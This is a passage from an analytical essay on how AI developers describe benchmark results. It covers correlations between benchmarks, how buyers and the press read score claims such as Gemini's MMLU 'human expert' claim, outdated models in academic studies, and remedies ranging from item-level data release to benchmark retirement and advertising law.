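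How widely the defense applies depends on why the scores are correlated. Epoch AI describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so progress on some tasks brings progress on the rest. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models improve at all of them because developers work on each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world, but in the contingent one, a high score is weak evidence that a model can do a task no developer has worked on.

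The scores give a small hint that models' abilities depend partly on what developers choose to work on. After the general component, Epoch AI found a second one, of borderline significance, that combined strength on agent tasks with weakness in vision and advanced mathematics. It was named "Claudiness" because Claude models scored highest on it. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. Studies also disagree about the number of underlying abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* cites studies that found one, two and three, and attributes the disagreement mostly to differences in which models and benchmarks the researchers included.

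### Hardt on rankings

Computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that model rankings carry over surprisingly well from one dataset to another, but scores don't. For instance, researchers built a dataset called ImageNot to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Hardt also calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as thinking they are fundamentally broken but fixable.

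Hardt thinks language models have weakened this stability. Developers train them on huge amounts of web text, and outsiders don't know how much of it resembles a given test. A worse model may have "simply crammed better for the test". In rankings that combine many tasks, adding weak models can also change the order of the best ones.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks, first as released and then after giving every model the same practice material for each benchmark. It measured agreement between benchmarks with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks disagreed about which of two models was better 24% of the time on average before the practice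 and 12% after it. For the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

The study supports the existence of a general ability, at least in the small open models it covers, which have at most 14 billion parameters. But agreement between benchmarks is strongest for what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which is how well it performs when it and its rivals have had the same preparation. Potential matters to a company that plans to train a model further. Announcements report results for the model as its developer prepared it, which is also how a ChatGPT subscriber gets it.

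### What a shared ranking leaves out

Even if every benchmark ranked models in the same order, we could not tell from the ranking what any model can do. The best model might complete 90% of an office's tasks or 9%. METR's maintainers and the automated tests both tended to favor newer models, but the maintainers accepted far fewer of the patches. Combining more benchmarks doesn't solve this. Epoch AI says that a value on its own general scale is "an abstract number" until someone converts it back into expected benchmark scores. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a similar point about single tests, that scoring 6 out of 10 doesn't make you 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

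The correlations also don't support comparisons between models and people, because they are calculated across AI models. *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human* notes that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, which makes it difficult to place both on a single scale.

Correlations can also be high just because newer models beat older ones at almost everything. For example, two tests might both rank three models from 2026 above three from 2024, but rank the models within each year in exactly opposite orders. The rank correlation across all six models would still be 0.54, which looks like fairly good agreement. But a buyer choosing among the 2026 models would find that the best one on one test is the worst on the other.

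*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between release date and general capability across 757 models. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the margin of error was wide enough to include no reduction. The effect of date is real, since newer models are better. But announcements mostly compare a new model with rivals released within the past few months, and Zhu recommends judging such models within the same release window.

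Training can raise a benchmark score without raising general ability. Shibaev and colleagues' bug-fixing models improved greatly on SWE-bench Verified, but most of their other programming scores fell. If the general-ability defense held for these models, those scores should have risen too. A score is therefore least reliable as a sign of general ability on the benchmarks that developers try hardest to improve on, which are often the ones they advertise.

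### Which claims survive?

Wrong benchmark labels hardly weaken a developer's claim that its new model is much stronger than last year's if scores rise on many benchmarks, including some that the developer had no particular reason to train for. The same evidence can show that a model is among the strongest available, but not which of two current models is better when their scores are a point or two apart.

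A developer that calls a model especially good at science should show that it does better on science tests than its results on other tests would predict. Google's Gemini 3 announcement had a table in which the model was state of the art on nineteen benchmarks. If those benchmarks mostly measure one ability, the table is strong evidence of that ability, but it doesn't establish nineteen separate strengths. A developer that defends a loose label by saying all the tests measure the same thing can't also present each win as a different achievement.

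Claims about what a model can do, such as "resolves software issues" or "outperforms professionals", have to be based on the tasks in the benchmark. For example, GDPval would be equally good evidence that models can produce documents from a clear brief even if its scores correlated with no other benchmark's scores.

Relabeling does the most harm when a score rises with general ability but the label names something different. Calling LiveCodeBench a reasoning test is fairly harmless because models that code well usually reason well too. But scores on BBQ, a bias benchmark, also correlate with reasoning, so a developer could improve a model's reasoning without reducing its bias and still report progress on bias.

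## What do outside readers come to believe from these descriptions?

A misleading benchmark description does little harm if readers know to ignore it. Researchers have interviewed people who choose models for a living and analyzed a lot of news coverage, but these studies provide little evidence of what the general public believes.

### People who choose models

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their work or decided not to. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The interviewees included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

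All of the participants used benchmarks to compare models. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it chosen. In academic research, a better score was usually enough to count as success, and one PhD student described the goal as "to just push the number higher". People working on products and policy nearly always wanted more evidence.

The interviewees found broad public benchmarks of little use. A software developer who had read MMLU's exam questions called them "awful". A PhD student working on medical AI had found that multiple-choice scores were a poor guide to how models did in the clinic. An engineer wondered whether a customer who sees every model score 70% to 80% on a legal benchmark should start using the models or wait for 95%. Many were writing their own tests, and others tried the models by hand.

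These interviews support the view that expert readers already discount what developers announce. The venture capitalist said that public benchmarking had "become like propaganda". If buyers test a model on their own work before paying for it, an imprecise description of a benchmark does them little harm.

But people may not describe their own habits accurately. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may have wanted to appear competent, and few professionals would admit to choosing a model from a press release. The team also sorted interview passages by topic. In 10 passages, a benchmark result led directly to a decision, in 14 it influenced a decision, and in only 2 did it make no difference. These are counts of passages, not people, and they include decisions about research, but they suggest that scores mattered more than some interviewees' remarks imply.

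The interviewees doubted that a score showed what a model could do, but they were comfortable using scores to compare models. Those comparisons can be the least reliable part of an announcement. For example, Anthropic's and Meta's scores for the same model on AutomationBench differed by almost a factor of two. A buyer who uses published scores only to draw up a shortlist could drop a good model because someone had tested it in a poor harness. The buyer's own tests would not reveal the mistake, because they would not include that model.

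The interviews took place in September 2024, before the release of GDPval and other benchmarks that imitate real work more closely. Buyers may pay more attention to those scores. OpenAI's economists found a link between GDPval gains and business use, but this doesn't show that the scores influence buyers, who may notice that a new model is better without relying on them.

### The press

Most people hear about a new model from the news or from other people, not from a developer's blog. In May 2024, Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, reviewed the research on AI journalism in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. He concluded that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that reporters often take claims about AI at face value. One of his main sources is a 2018 study of six British news outlets, summarized in the Reuters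 Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Nearly 60% of the articles in the study were about industry products, announcements and initiatives. A third of the people and organizations cited came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

These figures are weak evidence about benchmark claims. They predate ChatGPT, and a reporter can write about a product launch without believing what the company says.

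João Magalhães and Rik Smit reached a more mixed conclusion from articles published between June 2020 and September 2023 in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo*. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that journalists had often written about conflicts over AI between companies, governments and citizens, rather than simply hyping it. But the newspapers presented the technology itself as inevitable, which Magalhães thinks served the interests of large technology companies. In *Media Coverage of Artificial Intelligence*, Ranieri studied 104 articles from *Folha* and another Brazilian newspaper, *O Globo*, and found them superficial and uncritical. The two studies gave quite different impressions of *Folha*'s reporting, so the conclusions depend a lot on what researchers look for.

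*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) analyzed 208 articles about AI that three leading American newspapers published between July 2021 and June 2022. Most contained neither extravagant promises nor complaints that AI had fallen short, but the complaints were more common than the promises. An article's tone varied greatly with whom it cited.

| People cited in the article | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
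| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake in the AI product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The sources may not have caused the difference in tone. A reporter writing about a useful new product will naturally call the people who made it, and one writing about a scandal will call critics. The table is still a reason for caution about launch-day stories, because few outsiders have had time to try the model by then and the developer may be the only available source.

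### One claim on its way to the headlines

Google's December 6, 2023 announcement, *Introducing Gemini*, described Gemini Ultra as "the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU". The experts' score of 89.8% was an estimate.

Google did publish some qualifications. The announcement mentions a "new benchmark approach" that let Gemini think more carefully before answering. Google's product page notes that testers had prompted earlier models differently, which affects the comparison with GPT-4. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), makes the slightly weaker claim that the model was the first to "achieve human-expert performance" on MMLU.

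Several news outlets made clear that the claim was Google's. Platformer's *Google unveils Gemini* and Freethink's *Google’s new Gemini AI beats GPT-4 in 30 of 32 tests* both named the test and attributed the comparison with experts to the company. Freethink's headline compared Gemini with GPT-4 rather than with people. Gizmodo added "at least according to Google". The Associated Press story *Google’s Gemini AI launches to the public* (Liedtke and O'Brien, 2023) had a headline about the launch and the model's factual accuracy that didn't mention experts.

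Other outlets made the claim broader. MMLU stands for "massive multitask language understanding", and Hypebeast's *Google Debuts Its "Largest and Most Capable" AI Model, Gemini* (2023) treated that name as an ability at which Gemini was now better than human experts. Nunwick (2023), in *Google releases Gemini its largest AI model yet*, wrote that Gemini had outperformed "humans" in language comprehension testing, although MMLU's questions are about subjects such as physics and law. Bathgate, in *Google Gemini shows tech giant is still in the generative AI race*, had a subheading about beating humans on "benchmarks like MMLU", which implies more than one benchmark. Griffin's (2023) headline, *Google’s new Gemini AI beats OpenAI’s GPT-4 and humans at 57 subjects*, doesn't mention the test.

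New Atlas combined two of Google's claims into a bigger one. Google had announced that Gemini beat the previous best AI results on 30 of 32 benchmarks, and that it beat human experts on MMLU. New Atlas reported that Google claimed Gemini outperformed both GPT-4 and human experts "on nearly all major tests". Griffin's article has almost the same sentence. *Google's new AI chatbot beats OpenAI, human experts in tests* (Davidson, 2023) correctly attributed the claim about 30 benchmarks to Google, but opened by describing a race "to render human brains redundant".

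CryptoSlate weakened the claim, reporting that Gemini was the first AI system to surpass "average human performance" on the test. That was also wrong, because GPT-4 had already done far better than the untrained people who took MMLU. CryptoSlate then quoted Google's original sentence, so a careful reader could have spotted the mistake.

Future Timeline (2023) quoted Google's remark about the "new benchmark approach" in full, and also wrote that a human expert "is defined as 89.8%", which is closer to the truth than most versions. FutureCIO took the remark, which described how Google had run one test, as a description of the product. It listed among Gemini's key features the ability to use reasoning to evaluate data more carefully instead of relying on its first impression. This was an easy mistake to make because Google presented the unusual procedure as an advance and did not explain in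 the same sentence that the model had produced 32 answers to each question.

In July 2025, Chronicle India's *AI Model Outperforming Human Experts* still presented the claimed result as an important achievement and gave 89.8% as the "expert human score".

These articles aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often reporters make each kind of change. They do show that quoting accurately would not have solved the problem. A reporter who copied Google's sentence word for word, and added "Google said", still told readers that Google's model had beaten human experts, even though those experts had never taken the test.

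### Researchers in other fields

Readers can also come to underrate AI. A doctor or lawyer who distrusts company announcements may turn to academic studies, which often test older models.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, collected 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. They used an AI model to extract which models each paper had tested and what its abstract concluded. They then compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when that paper's researchers ran their tests, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

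The median paper tested a model that was 10.45 points behind the best one available. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. Gringras and Salahshoor also estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the models tested, and that this became more common over time.

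The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't report when the researchers ran their tests. Where the date was missing, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed it was 180 days before publication. Assuming a year instead reduces the median gap to 3.83 points. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about choosing a current model, so the figure for all papers could well be higher. The median paper was behind the best model under every assumption Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

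To show how this could mislead someone, they imagine a study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, without web search or other tools. The abstract concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis". A doctor who reads both would reasonably conclude that AI can't diagnose patients. Although the claim here is negative, as in the Gemini story a result about one model under particular conditions becomes a general statement about AI and people's work.

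Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions are out of date. They found no clear sign that papers with negative conclusions used weaker models than papers with positive ones. But even if both groups of papers used equally outdated models, readers can come away too pessimistic, because a newer model can probably still do the tasks an older one could, and may easily do tasks the older one failed.

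### Regulators and investors

The clearest evidence of what policymakers believe about benchmarks is in their laws. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, lists several places where the EU's AI Act relies on benchmarks. Article 15 concerns the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and Article 51 and Annex XIII concern which general-purpose models count as posing a "systemic risk". In an earlier version, Eriksson and colleagues add that two advisory bodies are expected to help develop benchmarks under the Act. They also mention an American executive order on AI, since revoked, and a set of US export rules.

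The researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, but the paper gives their own views. They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and concluded that benchmarks are currently "ill-suited" to be the only or main source of the assurances that policymakers want. The review is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it can't show how often, because the team deliberately looked for papers mainly about the faults of benchmarks and left out most papers that introduce or use them.

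A law that mentions benchmarks does not show what officials believe about them, nor does it oblige a regulator to accept a developer's description. Some officials treat scores with caution. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, the UK AI Security Institute's reports on AI trends present any one benchmark result as a snapshot. A policy researcher in Hardy and colleagues' study explained that a regulator needs to know what a model can actually do, and that learning it is better than last year's model doesn't settle whether it is dangerous.

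There is even less evidence about investors. Eriksson and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that companies use benchmarks to attract customers and investors, but investors may not respond as the companies hope. The venture capitalist in the interviews considered benchmarks a poor guide to whether a young company would succeed. But this was one person, and someone who funds start-ups may read scores differently from someone deciding whether to buy Google shares.

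### The general public

The press studies above analyzed articles and did not ask readers what they believed. Ranieri infers from the articles that Brazilian coverage limits readers' understanding of AI. Vicsek and colleagues point out that audiences rarely just adopt a newspaper's view, and that education and experience with a subject affect how they respond. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has seen its mistakes and may discount a headline comparing it to human experts.

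The effect of benchmark claims on public understanding is therefore inferred too. It is reasonable to infer that some people who saw "beats humans at 57 subjects" came away with an exaggerated idea of Gemini, but these studies don't provide enough information to estimate how many did or how exaggerated their idea was.

An experiment could measure this directly. The researchers would first pick a model and a few tasks that people care about, such as answering new medical exam questions, spotting a dangerous combination of drugs in a patient's notes, and writing a discharge letter that a doctor would sign. They would run the model on 100 examples of each, so that they knew its real success rate. Then they would randomly divide members of the public into four groups:

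1. The first group learns only that a company has released a new model.
2. The second reads that the model answered 90% of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions correctly.
3. The third reads that it is the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU.
4. The fourth reads the same claim, with a note that the expert score is an estimate and that the model produced 32 answers to each question.

Everyone would then estimate how many of the 100 examples of each task the model got right. Comparing the second and third groups would show the effect of the developer's wording, and comparing the third and fourth would show whether the qualifications help. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, about 390 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two groups. The whole experiment would need about 1,600 people, which a university team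 could afford.

The researchers would have to compare the estimates with the model's real success rates as well as with each other. Someone who last tried a chatbot in 2023 might start with an estimate that is far too low, and a boastful headline could then make it more accurate. Repeating the experiment with people who buy AI models for their employers would test whether they discount such claims as much as they say they do.

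## What would keep claims closer to what was tested?

No single remedy addresses all five kinds of mismatch between claims and tests: a new label, a new purpose, a wider claim, a comparison with people, and changed test conditions. Benchmark authors, developers, outside testers and regulators can each help reduce them.

### What benchmark authors can do

Bean and colleagues ended their review of 445 benchmarks with a checklist for authors. It has 27 items under eight recommendations:

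1. Define the ability, and state what the benchmark leaves out.
2. Measure only that ability, so that a model doesn't fail just because it gets the answer format wrong.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of possible tasks.
4. If the benchmark reuses older questions, explain their limitations.
5. Prepare for contamination, for example by keeping some questions secret.
6. Report margins of error and use statistics to compare models.
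7. Analyze the models' mistakes to find out why they fail.
8. Explain why the tasks are a good measure of the ability.

Benchmark authors would publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they had skipped. This mainly helps against new labels and wider claims. For instance, students take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it would do with larger numbers. Anyone who turned the exam into a benchmark and followed the checklist would have to disclose this limit.

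In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues list 46 criteria for assessing benchmarks, from defining the ability being tested to naming a contact person. One is that benchmark authors should describe how people should and shouldn't interpret or use the score. They rated 24 benchmarks from 0 to 15 on each criterion. The average was 10.7 for design and 6.1 for implementation, and 17 of the 24 had no easy script for reproducing the original results. MMLU came last with 5.5, while GPQA got 11.0. AI developers had reported scores on both without mentioning the difference in quality.

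A high BetterBench rating mostly means that a benchmark is well documented. Reuel and colleagues leave it to specialists to judge whether it measures the intended ability. Developers can also ignore good documentation, as xAI did with the warning in Humanity's Last Exam. Benchmark authors could make accurate claims easier by writing a one-line description for developers to copy. That would take minutes, far less work than analyzing errors or writing a secret set of questions.

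### What developers can do

The easiest fix is for developers to describe a benchmark's tasks and stated purpose beside the score. For GPQA Diamond, a developer could write "198 multiple-choice science questions, written for research on supervising AI". Readers could then spot a misleading label or a change of purpose. At fifteen words per benchmark, Google's table of nineteen benchmarks for Gemini 3 would need 285 more words. OpenAI did part of this in November when it described the tasks in the Vals Science Index. If there is room for only one, the tasks are more useful than the purpose, because readers can judge from them what a score supports, whatever the benchmark was built to measure.

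Publishing the harness deals with changed test conditions, provided the developer does so for every model in the table, including rivals' models. Developers usually give only some of the details. A company that doesn't want to reveal software it sells could still list the settings.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (April 2026) proposes that anyone who tests a model publish each question, the model's answer, the score for that answer and the test conditions, along with the total score. The researchers have built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models.

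These data can expose problems that a total score hides. One test in the archive, bAbI Task 15, is meant to measure basic deduction. A typical question lists which animals are afraid of which, mentions that Emily is a wolf, and asks what Emily is afraid of. The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the answers. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. So the differences between models seemed to reflect not only how well they could deduce but also, in part, which animal they tended to name.

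Publishing question-level results would help readers check wider claims and comparisons with people. If OpenAI had released them for o1 and for the experts it hired, anyone could have checked whether o1 beat the chemists at chemistry. This would take moderate effort. The answers already exist when a test ends, so nobody has to run the model again, but someone has to convert, check and upload the files and maintain the archive. Some public leaderboards already release such details, in inconsistent formats. It is less clear whether any leading developer does so for the scores it announces.

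### Independent tests and retirement

Independent runs, such as Epoch AI's, can show that a score depends on the developer's own harness. They can be expensive, and they can't correct a wrong description of what the benchmark measures, because they only produce another score.

Outsiders can also call for a benchmark's retirement. San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, give seven reasons for doing so.

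| Reason | Meaning or example |
| --- | --- |
| Saturation | Scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer say much about ability |
| Contamination | Models have memorized some of the material |
| Statistical bias | A model can find no anomalies and still score well, because most of the samples are normal |
| Wrong answers | One check found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions it examined |
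| Obsolete task | Unscrambling words may no longer be a useful test for reasoning models |
| Outdated assumptions | A test has models find one fact in a long text, but real uses require combining several |
| Changed meanings | Language or social conventions have moved on since the authors wrote the labels |

San Joaquin and colleagues deliberately set no thresholds for retiring a benchmark and expect precedents to build up, as in case law. A benchmark's creators, a government agency or an industry group could retire it, and would then publish the reasons, suggest a replacement and explain how to read the old scores. The creators could appeal. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU's AI Office keep a list of retired benchmarks, and that companies selling models in the EU update their model cards to match. They also think that developers have little reason to retire a benchmark that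 makes their models look good. OpenAI's withdrawal of support for SWE-bench Verified is only a partial exception, since its model was slightly behind the leader by then.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, propose a way to measure saturation. They compare the gap between the best and fifth-best scores with the standard error of that gap:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error

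saturation = exp(−R²)

The result is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than the error. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 scored at least 0.7, which was classed as high saturation.

That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they treat each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 96% on GPQA Diamond and the fifth-best scores 94%. Treating the 198 questions as about 14 gives a saturation of 0.94 (very high), while using all 198 gives 0.43 (moderate). When the team used the real numbers for every benchmark, only 18% stayed in the same category, although the order of the full sample changed little. The measure is therefore useful for deciding which benchmarks to review first, but is a poor way to decide when to retire one.

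*Benchmark Health Index* (2026) also considers how widely developers use a benchmark, so a worn-out test may look healthier just because they keep citing it. When a benchmark is retired, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes, people have to write a replacement, adopt it and agree on standards for it. Readers also lose the easy comparison with older models.

### What advertising law requires

In the United States, a company needs evidence before it makes an objective claim about its product, and gathering the evidence afterwards doesn't excuse it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984), which polices advertising, calls this evidence a "reasonable basis" and also requires it for claims that an advertisement only implies. The amount required depends on factors including the consequences of a false claim, the cost of getting evidence and what experts in the field consider reasonable. If the advertisement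 mentions a level of support, as in "tests prove", the company must have at least that much.

Someone could reasonably take "outperforms human experts" to mean that experts had taken the test. On that reading, Google would have needed experts' results to support its claim about MMLU, but it had only an estimate. The rule covers only objective claims, though, and a promise of "expert-level intelligence in everyone's hands" may be too vague to qualify. The law could therefore encourage a cautious company to make vaguer claims.

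The EU's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005) has a similar rule for sales to consumers. Under Article 12, courts and authorities can demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or too weak. Article 7 covers misleading omissions, which could matter when an announcement leaves out the harness.

US regulators have applied these principles to AI. The law firm Loeb & Loeb counted more than a dozen cases involving AI that the FTC brought or resolved between late 2024 and May 2026 (*When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering*, 2026). One closely resembles a developer making a claim broader than what was tested. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but according to the FTC, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text. The agency alleged that Workado had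 trained the model to classify only academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without competent and reliable evidence.

Another case shows that an independent benchmark can help a regulator. IntelliVision had advertised the accuracy of its facial recognition software, but according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Face Value*, the software fell outside the top 100 in NIST's tests. The FTC's order requires testing before further accuracy claims. Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* explains that this testing must be objective, done by qualified people, and generally accepted by experts.

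The settlement closest to a rule about benchmarks comes from Texas. Pieces Technologies, which sells AI that summarizes patients' records, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this was false or misleading. Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG’s Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024) reports that Pieces denied breaking the law and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain what any metric or benchmark in its advertising means and how it calculated the result. The duty lasts five years, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). Goodwin's *Texas AG Enters Into Settlement With Provider of Gen AI Tools* (2024) reports that, instead of giving these explanations, Pieces can have an independent auditor back up its claims. The method matters a lot for a rate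 this low, because even a tester who found no severe errors would need to check about 300,000 summaries to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000.

None of these cases is about the benchmark scores in a frontier developer's release announcement, and there may not yet have been such a case. A competitor might bring the first, since the Lanham Act also allows private lawsuits over false advertising (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026). A rival developer has the expertise to notice an unfair comparison and a motive to complain.

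### Rewriting an announcement

In March 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.4 had scored 75.0% on OSWorld-Verified, "surpassing human performance at 72.4%". A version that claims only what the test supports might read:

> GPT-5.4 completed 75.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a set of mostly small jobs in common programs on Linux. In 2024, students who had never used the programs completed 72.4% of an earlier version of the tasks.

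The revision replaces "human performance" with the people it refers to, "students who had never used the programs". It drops "surpassing" because such a small lead means little when the scores come from two versions of a test. The date and the words "an earlier version" let readers see this. The added description of the tasks should keep readers from assuming that the score covers long projects or specialized company software. OpenAI should also give the screen resolution in a footnote, since that setting affects the score.

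### Would any of this work?

The rewritten claim is 37 words long, and many readers may skip the second half. If space is short, OpenAI could write "GPT-5.4 completes three quarters of OSWorld-Verified's short Linux desktop tasks". This takes ten words because it leaves out the comparison with people, which is the part that needs explaining. An experiment like the one in the previous section could help show how many people would read the longer version.

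A developer that qualifies its scores may also look worse than one that doesn't. If one company compares its model with inexperienced students and its rival just says "humans", the rival's model sounds better. The professional buyers whom Hardy and colleagues interviewed already distrusted public benchmarks, so careful wording may do little harm with them, but it could mean fewer headlines. Rules that bind every developer would remove this disadvantage. They could come from advertising law or from benchmark authors, who could set conditions for publishing results, such as disclosing the harness, but would need some way to enforce them.

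The objection to question-level release is that it would speed up contamination. The April proposal responds that testers can hold some questions back, limit access or delay publication, and that developers can filter the published questions out of their training data. Outsiders can rarely check whether developers have done this filtering.

Keeping a benchmark's questions secret may not keep it useful for long either, though the evidence for this is weak. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but their sample had only four private ones, and a benchmark can become saturated without any contamination.

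For a private benchmark, a tester could publish only an ID number for each question, its subject and whether the model got it right. This would reveal almost nothing that a model could memorize. Outsiders could still compare two models question by question or calculate scores for each subject, but they couldn't check the answer key for errors.
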